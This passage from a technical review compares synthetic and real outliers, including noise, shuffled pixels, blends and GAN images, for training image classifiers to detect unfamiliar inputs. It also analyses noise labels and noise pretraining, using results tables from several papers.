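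The penalty can't explain the difference, because Kristiadi and colleagues used the same one and still found a large gain on house numbers. Training length might explain it, since Hendrycks and colleagues usually added outliers only in the final ten epochs, but they don't report the schedule they used with noise, so we can't tell.

The papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Hendrycks and colleagues limited theirs to cases where the known images are complex. The later results fit that limit fairly well, with large gains for Fashion-MNIST, smaller ones for SVHN, a gain on one collection for CIFAR-10 and almost none on average for CIFAR-100. All three papers found little or no benefit for CIFAR classifiers on ordinary photographs of other objects.

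### Transformers and pretrained networks

All the networks in these experiments were trained on small images, and none started from a large pretrained model. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of noise outliers on transformers or pretrained networks. Pretraining could strengthen or weaken the carryover from noise to natural images. A pretrained network already has features for many kinds of object, which might extend low confidence to more unknown things. But it can also distinguish noise from photographs from the start, so it would have even less to learn from the noise.

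Researchers have mostly moved to using real images as outliers. In 2022, Bitterwolf, Hein and colleagues trained on almost nine million OpenImages photographs and used uniform and smooth noise only for testing. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) applied outlier exposure to ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet that processes an image as a grid of patches. The outliers came from the training split of the same dataset that supplied the unknown test images. This is much easier than carrying low confidence over from noise to photographs, because the network has already trained on examples of what it must reject.

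*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) set a harder task, with 100 ImageNet classes as known classes, 800 other ImageNet classes as outliers and separate datasets for testing. Standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.858 and an FPR95 of 69%. The paper's method lowered FPR95 to 64%, but it also lowered AUROC to 0.808. Even with hundreds of classes of real photographs as outliers, these classifiers made many errors on unknown images.

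## Which other cheap synthetic outliers have been tried, and do they carry over better?

Plain noise has so little in common with photographs that a network can recognise it without learning anything about unknown objects. Researchers have therefore tried outliers that keep more of a real image, usually made by damaging or mixing training images. Several of these beat plain noise in direct comparisons. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the outliers themselves, because the method with the best results also changes the network and how it scores images.

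### An early comparison on handwritten digits

Weston, Collobert and colleagues (2006), in *Inference with the Universum*, compared four kinds of outlier long before the current methods existed. They trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten fives from eights, and added images that belonged to neither class, which they called the Universum. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Their method adds a penalty for each Universum image $x^*$:

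$$C_U \sum_{x^*} \max\big(0,\; |f(x^*)| - \varepsilon\big)$$

This pushes the score to within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the boundary between the two classes. The equivalent for a two-class softmax classifier would be a probability of one half for each class.

The four kinds of outlier were uniform noise, images drawn from pixel statistics, averages of a random five and a random eight, and real examples of the other eight digits. For the second kind, the program draws each pixel from the values that the same position takes in the training digits. The result is a speckled ghost of the two digits, with the right average shape but no pen strokes. The table gives the share of fives and eights that each classifier got wrong, in percent:

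| Universum | 500 training digits | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Uniform noise | 1.95 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Pixel statistics | 1.72 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Average of a five and an eight | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Other digits | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Uniform noise made no difference, and averages of two digits worked about as well as real digits. Weston and colleagues tuned the weight of the penalty on separate validation data, so useless outliers could receive a weight near zero. Noise might have been harmful if the weight had been fixed.

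Their analysis of the penalty suggests why noise failed. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with a squared penalty, and $n$ outliers with mean zero and covariance matrix $M$, the total penalty is

$$\sum_{x^*} (w \cdot x^* + b)^2 = n\,\big(w^{\top} M w + b^2\big)$$

The first term discourages the classifier from using directions in which the outliers vary. Centred uniform noise varies equally in all directions, with a variance of 1/12, so this term becomes $n\|w\|^2/12$. A support vector machine already contains a penalty on $\|w\|^2$, so the noise adds almost nothing. Averages of a five and an eight vary more in some directions than others. They differ in slant and thickness, but each contains one five and one eight, so they vary little along the direction that separates the classes. With these averages, the first term trains the classifier to ignore handwriting style but still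 lets it use the difference between the digits.

*An Analysis of Inference with the Universum* (Chapelle, Agarwal and colleagues, 2007) links the method to a support vector machine in a projected subspace, which fits this account. If the score had to be exactly zero on every outlier, $w$ would have to be perpendicular to every difference between two outliers, and the classifier could not use those directions. On 784-pixel digits, 785 noise images would be enough to rule out every direction. But the experiments used a non-linear classifier, so the linear formula is only a guide.

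Weston and colleagues also tried the other digits as outliers, one at a time. With 1,000 training digits, the error was 1.19% without outliers, 0.62% with threes, 0.84% with sixes and 1.08% with sevens. They suggest that threes and sixes help most because they lie in some sense between a five and an eight. But the ranking was different with 200 training digits, where sixes lowered the error from 3.03% to 2.40% and threes only to 2.97%. With the full training set, the classifiers made between one and five mistakes on 1,865 test digits, too few to rank the outliers.

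These figures all measure accuracy on known classes. They show that a classifier can learn something from artificial outliers that are easy to generate, if the outliers vary in the same ways as the training images, but not whether any of them would make the classifier less confident about letters or photographs.

### How much of a photograph each recipe keeps

Adding Gaussian noise to a training photograph produces an outlier that a classifier can't detect from crude cues such as the histogram or overall layout, but the grain remains as a cue. In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Neural Networks Using Noise Contrastive Priors*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) proposed noisy copies of the training data as a source of uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to this work in connection with their failed trial of noisy images.

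A program can also shuffle only some of the pixels. Shuffling a random 10% of a CIFAR image's 1,024 pixels moves about 102 of them, and the outlier looks like the photograph with coloured specks. Most edges survive, unlike in a full shuffle, but the specks are still easy to find because an isolated wrong pixel differs abruptly from its neighbours.

Hendrycks and colleagues make shuffled-patch outliers, also called jigsaws, by cutting an image into a four-by-four grid of squares and permuting them. In a CIFAR image each square is eight pixels wide, so an object part such as an ear or a wheel may fit inside one. The squares keep the image's real fine detail, colour and short edges, so a network that ignores the seams can recognise the outlier only by the wrong arrangement of its parts. However, the seams always run along the same rows and columns, which gives the network a new shortcut.

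Blending two photographs leaves no seams. Their arithmetic mean looks like a double exposure, with both sets of outlines at half strength. It has the same form of spectrum as a photograph, and its component waves still line up at the edges. Averaging two unrelated images lowers the contrast by a factor of about 1.4, which rescaling can undo. A geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two pixel values, is dark wherever either photograph is dark. Both kinds of blend leave the known objects partly visible, so the penalty trains the network to give low confidence even when an image contains, for example, a faint cat and a faint lorry.

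The average difference between neighbouring pixels shows how far each recipe moves an image from the originals. These are rough estimates for the illustrative photograph with a neighbour difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Outlier | Average neighbour difference |
|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.05 |
| Average of two such photographs | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 16 shuffled patches | 0.07 |
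| A random 10% of pixels shuffled | 0.09 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 added | 0.12 |
| All pixels shuffled | 0.28 |
| Uniform noise | 0.33 |

The threshold of 0.25 catches nearly all uniform noise but would miss every outlier in the first five rows. It would miss a jigsaw, for example, because only about a tenth of the neighbouring pixel pairs lie across a seam.

Procedural patterns are generated without photographs. A fractal, for example, can be drawn by picking a few random rules that each shrink and shift the plane, then repeatedly moving a point by a randomly chosen rule and colouring every pixel it lands on. The result has sharp outlines and detail at many scales, so it lacks two of the statistical features that make smooth noise easy to recognise. It still contains no object parts, and a background of one flat colour would be an easy cue. The argument that fractals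 should make better outliers than noise is based on image statistics, not experimental results.

Hendrycks and colleagues made jigsaws, both kinds of blend, and images with inverted or shifted colour channels, but used them only to choose the weight $\lambda$, not for training. Liznerski and colleagues describe a method by Tack and colleagues (2020) that trains a network to place slightly altered versions of an image close together in its feature space and strongly distorted versions far away. The distorted images play a role similar to that of outliers, but the method does not directly train the class probabilities.

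### Shuffling the pixels that matter to the class

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) has the most detailed comparison of damaged photographs. Its main idea is to destroy the object in a photograph but keep the background, so the network cannot rely on the background to recognise the class.

To find the object, the program uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the image, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It selects the pixels with the largest gradients, for example the top 10%, and shuffles them among themselves. Regmi calls these pixels "invariant" because they should identify the class whatever the background. The gradients come from the network being trained, so the selection is poor at first and improves as the network learns.

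Regmi compared this with shuffling a random selection of pixels, adding the gradient itself to the image, and adding Gaussian noise. Adding the gradient degrades the object but raises the score of the correct class, which should produce an outlier that is difficult for the network. The table gives the range of FPR95, in percent, over the settings Regmi tried. FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, averaged here over five collections that include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

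| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% of pixels shuffled, the most relevant to the class | 7.8 to 8.9 | 29.9 to 35.4 |
| 5% to 30% of pixels shuffled, chosen at random | 7.7 to 10.3 | 34.2 to 35.6 |
| All pixels shuffled | 10.0 | 36.6 |
| Gradient added | 9.3 to 10.4 | 39.2 to 48.2 |
| Gaussian noise added | 8.6 to 13.9 | 42.6 to 53.8 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly everything worked, including ordinary permuted-pixel noise (the third row). On CIFAR-100, class-relevant pixels gave the best single result and Gaussian noise did much worse. Class-relevant pixels were only modestly better than randomly selected ones, with an average FPR95 of 32.5% versus 34.7% over the four amounts Regmi tested for both (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%). At 20%, the random selection was slightly better. Regmi suggests that adding the gradient works poorly on CIFAR-100 because the network classifies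 only about 77% of its images correctly, so its gradients are a less reliable guide to the object.

A full shuffle gives an FPR95 of 36.6%, compared with 57.5% on the same five collections for an ordinary network with softmax confidence as its score. Noise hardly helped CIFAR-100 networks in the earlier experiments, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Regmi's networks differ from a CEDA network in more than their outliers.

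One difference is in the features, the numbers that the last layer turns into class scores. For every image, the network subtracts the mean of its $m$ features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant $\sigma$. The length of the resulting feature vector $\tilde h$ is then always

$$\|\tilde h\| = \sigma\sqrt{m-1}$$

With 512 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, for instance, every feature vector has length 11.3. An ordinary network can raise its confidence by producing longer feature vectors, but here only the direction can change, which limits how far one class's score can exceed another's. The theorem about scaled inputs no longer applies, because scaling up an image cannot make its feature vector longer.

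The penalty also differs from CEDA's because it compares the whole output with the even split. The paper defines it as the divergence of the output from the even split, which would make it a penalty on low entropy. But the derivative it gives, $p_k - 1/C$ for $C$ classes, belongs to the reverse divergence, which is the outlier-exposure penalty up to a constant. The two penalties have the same minimum but treat overconfident outliers very differently, because the entropy penalty's gradient fades as the confidence approaches one.

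Finally, the comparison of outliers probably does not use softmax confidence as the score. Its best CIFAR-10 result, 7.69% with a random 20% of pixels shuffled, has the same value and spread between runs as one that Regmi reports elsewhere for a different score, SCALE. With a variant of softmax confidence, the method gets 9.24% on CIFAR-10.

### How much of the gain comes from the outliers?

Regmi's comparison of outliers has no row for the same network without any. The nearest substitute is LogitNorm, a method that holds the overall size of the class scores fixed during training and uses no outliers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Regmi reports these values, with FPR95 in percent and AUROC after the slash:

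| Unknown images | Ordinary network | LogitNorm, no outliers | Regmi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five collections | 29.9 / 0.911 | 14.0 / 0.965 | 9.2 / 0.978 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.3 / 0.889 | 24.3 / 0.937 | 20.8 / 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1 / 0.872 | 34.4 / 0.910 | 31.5 / 0.915 |

LogitNorm alone achieves 77% of the reduction in FPR95 on the five collections and 87% of it on CIFAR-100. These shares are approximate because LogitNorm's constraint differs slightly from standardised features. Even so, most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 photographs, where smooth noise did almost nothing for a CIFAR-10 network, seems to be available without any outliers.

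The results for very weak noise support the same conclusion. Regmi's weakest Gaussian noise has a weight of 0.01, which is two or three steps of an 8-bit image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and less than one step if the inputs are standardised. Either way, the outlier looks exactly like the training photograph. Training with these outliers still gave an FPR95 of 8.7% on CIFAR-10, as good as most of the shuffles.

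If the network cannot tell the outlier from the original, the loss trains it both to predict the correct class and to be unsure about the same image. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the ideal confidence on known photographs is then 0.55. This amounts to strong label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a probability below one for the correct class. It may improve detection, but not by teaching the network anything about outliers.

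The same invisible noise was harmful on other datasets. Regmi also trained networks to identify a colour in CelebA, a collection of faces. With a noise weight of 0.01, the AUROC on clearly different images was 0.371, worse than guessing. With a weight of 0.05, it was 0.9998. An outlier evidently has to differ enough from the known images for the network to treat the two differently.

### Backgrounds that give the class away

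The choice of pixels matters more on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds whose class usually matches the background. A network can do well on it by looking at the water instead of the bird. Regmi tested it on images with the same kinds of background but different content, and on ordinary unknown images. These are the FPR95 values in percent:

| Pixels shuffled | Same backgrounds, random pixels | Same backgrounds, class-relevant pixels | Other images, random pixels | Other images, class-relevant pixels |
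|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5 | 13.2 | 22.5 | 15.4 |
| 10% | 24.3 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| 20% | 30.2 | 20.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| 30% | 32.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 45.2 | 45.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |

An ordinary network scored by its confidence got 60.4% on the images with the same backgrounds and 50.9% on the others. All the networks in the table have the same architecture and training, so differences between the rows come from the outliers. Detection gets steadily worse as the shuffle destroys more of the photograph. Selecting the class-relevant pixels gives better detection at every level below 100%, where the two selections are the same.

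This is the clearest evidence that outliers close to the training images work better than noise. But the outliers are backgrounds with no recognisable bird, which is almost exactly what the first test contains, so training on them is close to training on the test images. That similarity cannot explain the improvement on other images, from 36.1% to 15.4%, which is almost as large in proportion.

No single way of damaging an image is best for every dataset. Gaussian noise came last on the images with the same backgrounds, where its best setting reached 36.5%. The order was reversed on CelebA, where added noise reached 42.6% on faces with misleading surroundings, compared with 47.3% for the best shuffle. A full shuffle reached 62.1%, worse than the ordinary network's 56.0%. The CelebA results for random and class-relevant pixels are identical at 20% and 30%, where they should differ, so one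 set of values may be a copy of the other.

### Images from a generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce outliers that resemble photographs without copying any. It trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from real ones. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier at the same time and steered the generator towards images near the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier learned to give these images low confidence. Their pixel statistics, edges and colours can all be close to those of the training set, which should remove most of the shortcuts a classifier can use to recognise noise.

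Lee and colleagues adjusted both networks with samples from each collection of unknown images that they later tested on. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the method with its default settings and one classifier for all tests. They then trained the same classifier further with real outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their FPR95, in percent, is the share of known images that the classifier flags when it catches 95% of the outliers:

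| Trained on | Measure | Ordinary | With GAN images | With GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN images improved AUROC but made FPR95 worse. The two can move in opposite directions because AUROC counts all pairs of known and unknown images, while FPR95 depends on the outliers hardest to catch. To catch 19 of 20 outliers, the threshold must sit at the second-highest confidence among them. If training lowers the confidence on most outliers but raises it on that one, more known images fall below the threshold, even if more pairs are ranked correctly. A user who wanted to catch nearly all unknown images would have been better off with the ordinary classifier.

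The classifier in the last column had already trained with the GAN, so its results do not isolate the effect of real outliers. But in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a narrower network with real outliers and no GAN, and got an AUROC of 0.978 and an FPR95 of 9.5%. The GAN stage was probably not what made the results in the last column so good. Three of the eight collections in these averages are synthetic noise, so the effect of training with GAN images could be larger or smaller on natural photographs alone than the table suggests.

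The benefit may be small because the generator is trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier is already unsure between at least two classes there, and the gradient of the penalty shrinks as the output approaches an even split across classes. Such images may therefore change the classifier little, even if they resemble photographs. GANs also take much more compute than shuffling pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues left out their larger image datasets because the GAN could not reliably generate such images.

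### A single real photograph

Results with real outliers suggest how good synthetic ones would have to be. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors to accept one class of ImageNet photographs and reject others. They reached an AUROC of 0.793 with a single well-chosen natural image as the outlier. An ordinary two-class classifier trained with 256 random natural images as outliers beat the best published results on that benchmark, including those from methods that used tens of thousands of outliers.

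Deep networks evidently do not need artificial outliers that cover the space of possible images, which is surprising because the older theory requires this coverage. A network can use a few photographs to learn features, such as the shape of an unfamiliar object, that also separate many other photographs from the known class.

Detecting outliers to a single class is easier than lowering the confidence of a classifier with ten or a hundred classes, because a single class varies less. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into one accepted group, the detectors needed more outliers to reach their best results. Random natural images also helped little with textures and with defects in manufactured parts, where the anomaly can be a scratch on a screw. For such defects, some methods they cite add artificial flaws to images of intact parts. Damaged training images could be better outliers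 whenever the unknown images differ from the known ones in small details.

The detectors needed very few outliers on colour photographs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary classifiers needed many to do well, but the one-class method did well even with one.

### Realism, diversity or closeness

Realism alone does not predict which outliers work. A photograph with faint noise looks far more realistic than one with all its pixels shuffled, but on CIFAR-100 the full shuffle gave an FPR95 of 36.6% and the faintest noise gave 42.6% (lower is better). GAN images are also more realistic than shuffled pixels, but Hendrycks and colleagues got only small gains from them, although in a different network. Real outliers outperform synthetic ones on average in every experiment that compares them on natural photographs, but large collections of real images are also more varied than anything made from the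 training set.

Hendrycks and colleagues have some evidence that variety is what makes outliers useful. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real photographs of the same size and style as those in CIFAR-100, but they show only ten kinds of object. In the opposite direction, they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more outliers with fewer false alarms. The value was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and more classes barely changed it. In their main experiment, it was 59.2% for the ordinary classifier and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. That experiment also included CIFAR-100 among its test collections. If the experiment with CIFAR-100 outliers did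 too, the classifier had already trained on some of the classes it had to reject.

The number of images matters less. Cutting the outliers drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 made a negligible difference. In Weston and colleagues' digit experiment, 500 averaged digits lowered the error from 0.83% to 0.66%, and 5,000 lowered it only to 0.57%. Noise is an extreme case because a program can generate millions of different noise images that are all alike in the features a network uses.

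Closeness to the training images explains the Waterbirds results best, and it also fits the digit results. Weston and colleagues measured how strongly each outlier digit correlates, pixel by pixel, with fives and eights. With 1,000 training digits, threes, which correlate most, gave the lowest error, and sevens, which correlate least, gave the highest. Sixes are an exception because they worked much better than twos despite correlating no more strongly with fives and eights.

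Training outliers can be unlike the unknown images that the classifier later receives. Using natural photographs as outliers cut an SVHN classifier's FPR95 on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%, even though icons and emojis look nothing like photographs. However, the outliers must lack or distort some feature of the known images that many unknown images also lack or distort. A partly shuffled photograph meets this condition only if the network detects that the object is missing, rather than just detecting the specks.

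## Do the label given to the noise and the moment of training matter?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on noise alongside labelled photographs, with equal class probabilities as the target for the noise. The noise can instead carry an extra "none" label or a random label, and it can come before the photographs. On natural images, changing the noise's label has made little reliable difference. Training on noise first does not train the network to tell noise from photographs, but the evidence for this approach comes from small networks.

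### What each target does to the output

A none class gives the classifier one more output, as the rejection class did in the negative training of the early 1990s. If its score is $f_0$, the probability of a known class $k$ becomes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose again that "cat" scores 5 and the nine other classes score 0. With a none score of 0, the probability of "cat" is 0.94, the same as without the extra output. It falls to 0.49 when the none score is 5, and to 0.007 when it is 10. Confidence can therefore drop below 0.1, which is impossible with ten classes alone. However, the extra output lowers confidence on an unfamiliar photograph only if its score rises.

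The ideal output also differs. With the densities $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ of photographs and noise, the loss is smallest at

$$q_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{none}} = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Sharing $q_{\text{none}}$ equally among the $K$ classes gives exactly the ideal output of the outlier-exposure penalty. The none class also separates the two causes of low confidence. In the euro coin example, the none class would get almost no probability for the side that all countries share, and almost all the probability for a poker chip.

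With random labels, each noise image gets one of the ordinary classes, drawn afresh every time. The average loss over the possible labels is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[-\log p_y(z)\big] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)$$

which is the outlier-exposure penalty. Random labels therefore train the network towards an even split too, only less steadily. At the even split, a single random label still pushes its class up with a strength of 0.9 and the nine others down with 0.1 each. These pushes cancel over many draws. If every noise image instead kept its first label, a large network could memorise the pairs and become confident about each image.

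### Four targets on the same noise

Kristiadi and colleagues compared several targets on smooth noise. One was the none class and another the outlier-exposure penalty, which they derive by attaching all $K$ labels to every outlier. A third, "soft labels", treats each label as a list of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists. If $y$ is the label and $q$ the network's output, the loss is, up to a constant,

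$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log\Gamma(\gamma q_k) - (\gamma q_k - 1)\log y_k\Big]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ a fixed number that sets how tightly labels should cluster around the output. For noise, every $y_k$ is $1/K$, so the second term adds up to a constant. The first is smallest at the even split.

For a labelled photograph, $y_k$ is 0 for every wrong class, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers makes the loss computable, but the label's effect on the correct class's score is then proportional to $q_y(1-q_y)$. This almost vanishes when the network gives the correct class a probability near zero, which is when the effect should be strongest. Under ordinary cross-entropy the effect is $1-q_y$, which is close to 1 in that case. A fourth target, "mixed labels", avoids the problem by using the Dirichlet loss only for the noise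 and cross-entropy for the photographs.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for networks with a Laplace approximation. This method places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrower for weights that strongly affect the loss, and averages the network's predictions over 20 random sets of weights drawn from it. The "all" columns are the published averages, which include uniform noise and the smooth noise used in training. The "natural" columns average only the results on real images.

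| Target for the noise | SVHN, all | SVHN, natural | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in training | 17.1 | 18.9 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| None class | 10.5 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| Soft labels | 93.7 | 94.8 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| Mixed labels | 14.4 | 16.9 | 28.4 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| Outlier-exposure penalty | 10.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 56.4 | 75.9 |

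In the published averages for CIFAR-10, the none class beats the outlier-exposure penalty by almost nine points. Uniform noise accounts for 87% of that lead, and the lead shrinks to less than two points on natural images. For CIFAR-100, the none class lowers the published average by 17 points and makes detection of natural images slightly worse. Mixed labels look best there, with a gain of four points, but they made the average four points worse in a second group of networks, which used variational Bayes instead of the Laplace approximation.

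The choice of target mattered more when the outliers were real photographs. With ImageNet photographs, the none class beat the outlier-exposure penalty on natural images by 3 to 6 points in all four comparisons (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both Bayesian methods). With smooth noise, it was 1 to 2 points better on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 6 points worse on CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend the none class as the best method overall, but mainly because of the results with real outliers.

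They also found that the none class works less well on damaged photographs of known things. Snow or motion blur makes a photograph more like an outlier, so the classifier assigns some of the probability to the none class and too little to the correct one. A user who wants a low-confidence "cat" label for a blurry photograph of a cat may get "none" instead.

### The soft-label failure

The FPR95 of 93.7% on SVHN is little evidence about how well the network detects unknown images, because the classifier itself had stopped working. It identified only 18.8% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 97.4% without noise. Always answering with the most common digit would get about 20%. A confidence score unrelated to whether an image is known would have an FPR95 of 95%, which is very close to this network's result.

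The same target worked on SVHN with variational Bayes, where accuracy was 97.3%, but with that method accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-100 to 1.0%, which is chance for a hundred classes. Two of the ten soft-label networks trained with smooth noise failed in this way, and none of the ten trained with ImageNet photographs did. The target therefore seems to be unstable rather than specifically unsuitable for house numbers. For the Laplace network on SVHN, the published results don't show whether training failed or the random draws ruined weights that had worked.

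The Dirichlet loss on the photographs is the more likely cause of the collapse. Training with mixed labels applies the same loss to the noise, and none of those networks collapsed. Soft labels also lowered accuracy where training succeeded. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100.

On simple grey images, soft labels were the best target. For Fashion-MNIST networks with a Laplace approximation, the average FPR95 on natural and handwritten images was 75.9% without noise, 37.4% with the outlier-exposure penalty, 31.9% with mixed labels and 17.0% with soft labels. Mixed and soft labels treat the noise identically, so the 15-point difference between them comes from the target for the labelled images. The Dirichlet loss discourages probabilities near zero on those images, much as label smoothing does.

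### A none class that refills itself

A none class trained on Gaussian noise alone invites the usual shortcut, since the network can recognise the noise by its grain. Suhail, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to remove such shortcuts one after another. They call the extra output a garbage class, and their training runs in a loop:

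1. Fill the garbage class with Gaussian noise and train for one epoch on the noise and the labelled images.
2. Invert the network, which means computing input images that it assigns to each of its classes.
3. Add these images to the garbage class and train for another epoch, with weights in the loss that compensate for the unequal class sizes.
4. Repeat until the computed images begin to look like training images.

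After the first epoch, the network may classify an image without grain as a "cat" even if it shows nothing recognisable. Inversion finds such images, and the next epoch trains the network to reject them. ACET similarly searches for inputs that make the network confident, but it stays close to a given noise image.

The table shows each network's accuracy on its own test images and the share of unknown images it accepted, both in percent. A network accepts an unknown image when it puts the image into a known class instead of the garbage class.

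| Trained on | Accuracy on its own test images | MNIST accepted | Fashion-MNIST accepted | SVHN accepted | CIFAR-10 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | – | 10.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6 | 14.8 | – | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| SVHN | 89.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 | – | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 11.8 | – |

The CIFAR-10 network accepted 11.8% of the house numbers, while the ordinary network that Kristiadi and colleagues trained with plain smooth noise accepted 7.3% at a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The comparison is rough because the networks and decision rules differ, but it gives no sign that the loop does better. The accuracies on known images are also modest, and some of the errors may be known images assigned to the garbage class.

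Suhail and colleagues present the method in a two-page student abstract. They do not compare it with a competing method or with a version that keeps only the initial noise, so how much the refilling contributes is unknown. They also did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which noise has helped least. They write that, on average, even the known image with the lowest confidence scores higher than the misclassified unknown image with the highest. Taken literally, this would mean near-perfect separation of the images that escape the garbage class, but they give no figures for it.

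The loop could also cause a problem at a late stage, when the computed images closely resemble training images. The network is then trained to output both "cat" and "garbage" for nearly the same input. If the two labels are equally common and equally weighted for such inputs, the ideal network gives each a probability of one half.

### Noise before the photographs

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, first train a network on Gaussian noise with random labels, drawing both afresh at every step. They then train it on labelled photographs in the usual way, without noise.

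A network is overconfident before it has learned anything because standard initialisation gives its weights random values, so the class scores differ by chance. If ten class scores have a standard deviation of 1, the typical confidence is about 0.3, while an untrained network's accuracy is 0.1. Cheon and Paik found that untrained networks had high confidence on noise and a bias towards some classes. After training on noise, the networks divided their confidence almost evenly among the classes, and the bias was barely detectable. Accuracy stayed at chance because the labels were unrelated to the inputs.

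They mainly wanted to improve calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ test images into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in group $m$. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of 100 images and gets 45 of them right, its accuracy on that group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence. If it has a confidence of 0.5 on the other 40 and gets half of them right, that group adds no error, and the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. The collapsed CIFAR-100 network with soft labels had an ECE of 0.1%, because its confidence was as low as its accuracy.

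The experiments used fully connected networks with two to six layers of 256 units, trained on between 500 and 32,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Cheon and Paik publish the ECE and AUROC values only as graphs, together with significance tests:

- For six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, confidence exceeded accuracy without the noise stage. With it, the average gap over ten networks was not significantly different from zero (P = 0.432).
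- The noise stage lowered the ECE at every depth and dataset size they tried, most of all for deep networks with little data.
- The networks with the noise stage also became more accurate. To check that this did not explain the better calibration, Cheon and Paik compared two networks at moments when their accuracies were equal, and the one trained on noise first still had the lower ECE.
- On SVHN, their only collection of unknown images, confidence was lower and the AUROC higher (P < 0.001, ten networks of each kind).

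The significance tests show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. SVHN is also a favourable choice, because it is the only natural image dataset on which ordinary noise training reliably helps a CIFAR-10 network.

### Why the order changes what the network learns

When a network trains on noise and photographs together, it has to produce different outputs for them, and the simplest way to do this is to detect the noise. In a noise-only stage, there is nothing to tell apart, so the network can meet the objective by shrinking all its scores, which lowers its confidence on every kind of input. Cheon and Paik found that during the noise stage, confidence on CIFAR-10 and SVHN photographs also fell towards 0.1, although the network had never trained on a photograph.

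The second stage can undo this because it has no penalty on confidence. Training on labelled photographs raises the scores for their classes, and the loss does not limit how much those scores also rise for a photograph of a giraffe. The theorem about scaled inputs still applies, because the result is an ordinary ReLU network. Low confidence on unknown images now depends on the second stage leaving the network's outputs for them almost unchanged.

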